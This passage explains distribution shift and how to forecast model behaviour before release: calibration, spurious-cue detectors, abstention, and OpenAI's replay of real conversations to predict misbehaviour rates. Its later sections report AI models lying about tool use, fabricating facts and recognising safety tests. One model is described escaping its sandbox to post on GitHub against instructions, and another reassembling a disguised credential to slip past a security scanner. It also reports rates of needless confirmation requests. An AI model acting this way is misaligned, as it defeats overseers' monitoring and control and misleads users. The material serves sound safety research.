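A model that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. The earlier diagnostic model was 90% accurate at the training hospital and 77.5% accurate at a clinic with more older patients. If it reported 90% confidence for every patient, it would be calibrated at the hospital but overconfident by 12.5 percentage points at the clinic. If it instead reported its accuracy for each age group, 95% for younger patients and 70% for older ones, it would be calibrated at both places. Under label shift, even separate confidence levels for each age group are not enough, because the probability of disease given the same image changes.

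A spurious cue can do far more damage. In the simplified Waterbirds task, the most accurate rule follows the background instead of the bird's features. Its ideal confidence is 99.4% when the two agree and 68% when they conflict. If the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% in training to 5% in deployment, the rule's accuracy also falls from 95% to 5%.

| | Stated confidence | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment |
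|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 99.4% | 99.4% | 32% |
| Cues conflict | 68% | 68% | 0.6% |
| All images | | 95% | 5% |

The model was perfectly calibrated before the shift, but its confidence scores can no longer be used as probabilities after it. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.90 in both settings, because it is still more likely to be right on images where the cues agree. A high AUC after a shift is therefore no evidence that a confidence threshold chosen before the shift is still safe.

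### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a detector that scores how closely each input resembles the training data, often using the model's output, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether spurious cues cause errors in such detectors. They trained image networks on Waterbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the detector on landscapes without birds, which share the background cue, and on unrelated pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted.

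| Unfamiliar images | Background matches in 50% of training images | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes of water or land | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |
| Varied scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |

This is probably because a network that has learned to associate water with waterbirds makes a confident prediction from water alone. The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. In a similar test on hair colour, where most grey-haired people in the training photographs were men, they classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

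The correlation is only part of the explanation. The detector accepted most of the landscapes even at 50%, when the background carried no information about the bird, presumably because landscapes look like the training images whatever the correlation. The results for landscapes also varied by about 12 points between the four training runs, so the rise from 59.9% to 74.4% could partly be chance. The rise for the varied scenes is much clearer.

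Detectors that use a network's internal features instead of its output were far better at spotting unrelated pictures. One such detector measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of each class. When backgrounds matched in 70% of training images, it wrongly accepted only 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, compared with 47.5% for a detector based on ordinary confidence. On the landscapes, its error rate was only slightly lower, at 69.4% compared with 74.7%. Ming and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that inputs containing only the spurious cue can get arbitrarily high confidence. The networks they tested are small and old by current standards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size.

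Detectors of this kind cannot help with pure concept shift, because the inputs remain familiar and only the correct answers change.

### When abstaining helps

A system that can recognise its likely errors can abstain and pass those cases to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs e and a referral costs h. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × e < h, or p > 1 − h/e.

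If a mistake costs 200 dollars and a referral costs 10, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 95%. If a mistake costs 10,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 99.9%. If the system is well calibrated, its stated confidence can be used as p. Discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, determines how many errors the threshold removes for a given number of referrals.

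Abstaining can't raise the accuracy of the erratic agent described earlier if it must decide before attempting a task, because its chance of success is 80% on every task. Abstaining can help the steady agent a great deal if the tasks it fails can be identified in advance. In the shifted Waterbirds example, answering only when the cues agree raises accuracy from 5% to 32%, but the developer who chose that rule expected 99.4%.

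Rabanser and colleagues tested how much accuracy agents would gain by dropping the tasks on which they were least confident. On GAIA, most models gained modestly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had dropped tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained anything there, and 26 tasks are too few to measure the gain precisely.

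The need for good confidence estimates also depends on whether someone reviews the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own. Developers can require human approval for irreversible actions however confident the agent is, but this protects users only if the software enforces it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, once made a purchase without getting the user's required confirmation.

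## Predicting behaviour in deployment before release

A clinic considering a diagnostic model can usually supply thousands of its own X-rays, but it may not have radiologists free to label them. Some methods try to predict the model's accuracy at the clinic from these unlabelled images and the training hospital's labelled test set. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can use an AI judge to grade any answer, but has to guess what people will ask the new version because nobody has used it before release.

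### Counting confident answers

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new images. It is right only if the model is still calibrated there, which it often isn't after a shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't require calibration:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labelled test set.
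2. Find the confidence threshold that this same share of test answers exceeds.
3. Apply the threshold to the deployment inputs. The share of answers above it is the predicted accuracy.

The earlier diagnostic model was 90% accurate at the training hospital, so the confidence threshold is set so that 10% of its answers there fall below it. Suppose 5% of answers about younger patients and 30% of answers about older patients fall below the threshold, matching the error rate in each group. At the clinic, where only 30% of patients are younger, 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5% of answers fall below it. The method therefore correctly predicts 77.5% accuracy, even if nobody recorded the patients' ages. But if 10% of answers in each group fall below the threshold, the method predicts 90%, which is 12.5 points too high.

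Garg and colleagues compared predicted with true accuracy on many image and text datasets. These are average errors in percentage points, after the researchers had calibrated each model on its original data:

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
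| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The errors were largest when familiar classes included subtypes that were absent from the training data. An example would be a model that learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the method works for a simple linear classifier that relies partly on a spurious cue, however often the cue accompanies the label in deployment. The proof assumes that the true feature determines the label perfectly and keeps the same distribution. Without that assumption, a spurious cue can make the method overestimate accuracy. In the simplified Waterbirds task, the background rule is 5% accurate when only 5% of backgrounds match the bird. Its average confidence is still 72%, and thresholding predicts 69% accuracy if ties are broken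 at random.

### Measuring agreement between models

Accuracy on the line offers another way to predict accuracy, but finding the slope and offset of the line normally takes labelled deployment data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute for the labels. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires no correct answers. When accuracies fell on a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and offset:

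Φ⁻¹(agreement under Q) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(agreement under P) + offset.

A developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates of many pairs of networks, then use it to predict deployment accuracy from test accuracy. Suppose one pair agrees on 97% of the hospital's images and 88.6% of the clinic's, and another agrees on 90% and 76.6%. The line through these points has slope 0.8 and offset −0.3, as in the earlier example, so a network with 95% test accuracy should be 84.5% accurate at the clinic.

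On the satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's agreement with the others, predicted accuracy on these images with an average error of 1.3 points. On the tumour images from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² was 0.26 and 0.23), and the average error was 5.5 points, still less than half that of thresholded confidence. A developer could have seen the poor fit for agreement from unlabelled images, and so known that the prediction was doubtful.

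The developer doesn't need to train many networks, because estimates made from versions saved during a single training run were off by an average of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two rebuilt test sets. But the slopes matched only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. Networks can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

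### Two clinics with identical images

No method can predict a model's accuracy from inputs alone without an assumption about the shift. For example, two clinics could receive the same X-rays but use different diagnostic criteria. Clinic A uses the training hospital's criteria, while Clinic B uses revised criteria that reverse the correct answer for 10% of patients. As in the earlier example, the model is 95% accurate at A and 86% at B. A method that uses only the X-rays would give the same estimate for both clinics, so it would be wrong for at least one.

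A method that has only the model, the hospital's labelled data and the clinic's unlabelled images receives the same information in both cases. It must therefore give the same estimate, e, for both clinics. But

|e − 95| + |e − 86| ≥ 9,

so the estimate is wrong by at least 4.5 points at one of them. If B's criteria reversed every answer, the model would be 5% accurate there and the error would be at least 45 points at one clinic. More images would not help, because the argument holds for any number of them. Nor would the check on agreement, since the networks agree equally often at both clinics.

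Garg and colleagues proved more generally that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine P(Y given X) there. Anyone who knew P(Y given X) could also work out the best possible classifier. Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, isn't enough. In the earlier example, where shadows appear on 31% of a clinic's X-rays, a rule that diagnoses disease whenever there is a shadow is 87% accurate under label shift and 82% accurate under covariate shift.

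According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on predicting a model's behaviour in deployment still relies on strong assumptions about the source of the distribution shift.

### Bounding the effect of missing variables

If a developer can't rule out hidden differences, it may still be possible to limit how much damage they could do. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, consider variables that a language model can't use. Some are outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but disappear when the model converts it into numbers. Importance weighting based on what remains can't correct for either. The researchers bound the error that results:

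true loss ≤ adjusted loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The developer can use the data to estimate σ, which measures how poorly the available variables predict the model's loss on each example, and ν, which measures how uneven the importance weights are. The other three depend on the missing variables: C_Y is how much these variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely these two effects coincide.

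The age example shows how the bound works. If nobody recorded age and the developer has no other variables, every weight is 1 and the adjusted error rate is 10%. Here σ = 0.3 and ν = 1. Someone who knew the ages could calculate that C_Y = 1/3, C_D = 1.25 and ρ = 1. The bound is then

0.10 + 1 × 1/3 × 1.25 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.225,

which is exactly the error rate at the clinic. A developer without the ages has to assume a value for the product ρ × C_Y × C_D. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some variables that are available and measuring how much their absence matters, but the variables that are really missing may matter more.

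The researchers tested the approach on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially those that required a different solution method. The bound reached the true performance once the assumed strength of the missing variables was high enough. However, the researchers could see which strength was needed because they had the correct answers, and a developer making a forecast could not.

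### Replaying old conversations

With records of past use and an AI judge, a chatbot's developer can grade a new model's answers to real users before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each message and discard the rest.
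2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Use an AI judge to count each known kind. Its frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. They removed identifying information and kept only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

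The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper evaluates the April forecasts.

The table shows some of the results per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

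| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
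| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of about 1.5 across all the forecasts. The median for GPT-5.4 was also about 1.5, and 15 of its 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

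To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This splits each error into two parts:

forecast / actual rate = conversation factor × environment factor.

The conversation factor, which is the forecast divided by the rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, reflects changes in what users wrote. The environment factor, which is the rate from those conversations divided by the actual rate, reflects differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation's main fault was generating answers with different software from the real service, and they have since corrected this.

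### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI already tested new models on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). When the researchers included every kind of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

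This comparison is somewhat generous to the simulation. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any model. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, and a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The simulation did not clearly beat this forecast. It was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). A forecast scores worse the less probable it made the observed count. The simulation gained by predicting the rise in lying about tools, but lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining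 deficit.

When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. When the rate had changed less, the simulation was closer in 3 of 9. Using the old rate as the prediction is hard to improve on when little changes, but this method can never predict an increase.

Williams and colleagues also disclose an error in their registered data, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it made the simulation compare less favourably with the previous rate. After another correction, to the Challenging Prompts forecasts, the simulation beat them in six of nine categories instead of eight. They made both corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed, although it is statistically significant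 (p = 0.047).

The audit for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is a single, fairly common behaviour found in hindsight. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4. If it catches any kind that appears at least ten times, the researchers are unlikely to have missed one that occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations, because a kind that common would appear around 20 times in 700,000 conversations.

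### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary safety tests can also underestimate misbehaviour because models may recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 of the prompts it takes for tests and 1 in 100 of the rest. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it misbehaves 0.02% of the time in testing and 0.95% in use. The tests would therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of almost 50, even if their prompts covered every relevant topic.

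*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses the general case, in which an input feature that triggers unsafe behaviour is rare in tests but common in deployment. An ordinary test may contain too few inputs with that feature to reveal the behaviour.

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and monitored the original model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering tests or oversight.

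| Source of the conversation | Copy classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. Its ability to spot a test doesn't prove that spotting one changed the original model's behaviour. However, the monitors judged that thoughts about oversight influenced decisions far more in the tests for scheming and cheating than in real use.

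The problem has grown since GPT-5.2. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra considerably less useful.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection also used in LENS. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

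*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Although the replayed conversations date from long before GPT-5.1 existed, they produced calculator hacking in that model at a similar rate to real use. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the study had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

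Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, which the judge uses to detect some kinds of deception. In the main paper, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for such misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### New uses and longer tasks

Replaying old conversations assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract different users and requests, and a new tool can create opportunities for failure that are absent from past conversations. Williams and colleagues tested four versions of one product over about seven months, and caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in capability. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes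 to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

The simulation also replaces only one answer, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling or extreme-value forecasts might extend it to rarer failures, but only those that the old conversations can elicit.

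Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Testing an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. They showed a third model a real and a simulated record side by side. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulating model had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Records of the original work help less when the new agent takes very different steps from those recorded.

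OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. Once, when told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on the public website GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so records of their behaviour would contain little evidence of what a more persistent model might do.

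In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled it while the program ran, so the whole credential was never scanned. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a test or monitor that checks one action at a time could miss the problem.

### Staged release and monitoring

OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then restored limited access. When the company replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It has reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed.

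Releasing a model in stages gives developers evidence that no replay can provide, because the new model interacts with real users and real tools. It can also reveal rarer failures. If the new model handled one percent of ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion daily messages, or 25 million, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would appear about 2.5 times a day, though the developer would still have to notice it. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, describes a release over several weeks that began only with users approved by the White House.

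Monitoring every action takes a lot of compute and can interrupt harmless work. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When serious misbehaviour is rare, most of the sessions that a monitor stops may be false alarms. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has been adjusting them since to reduce needless interruptions.

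Failures found in this way have already happened, and stopping the model may not undo them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published on GitHub, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.
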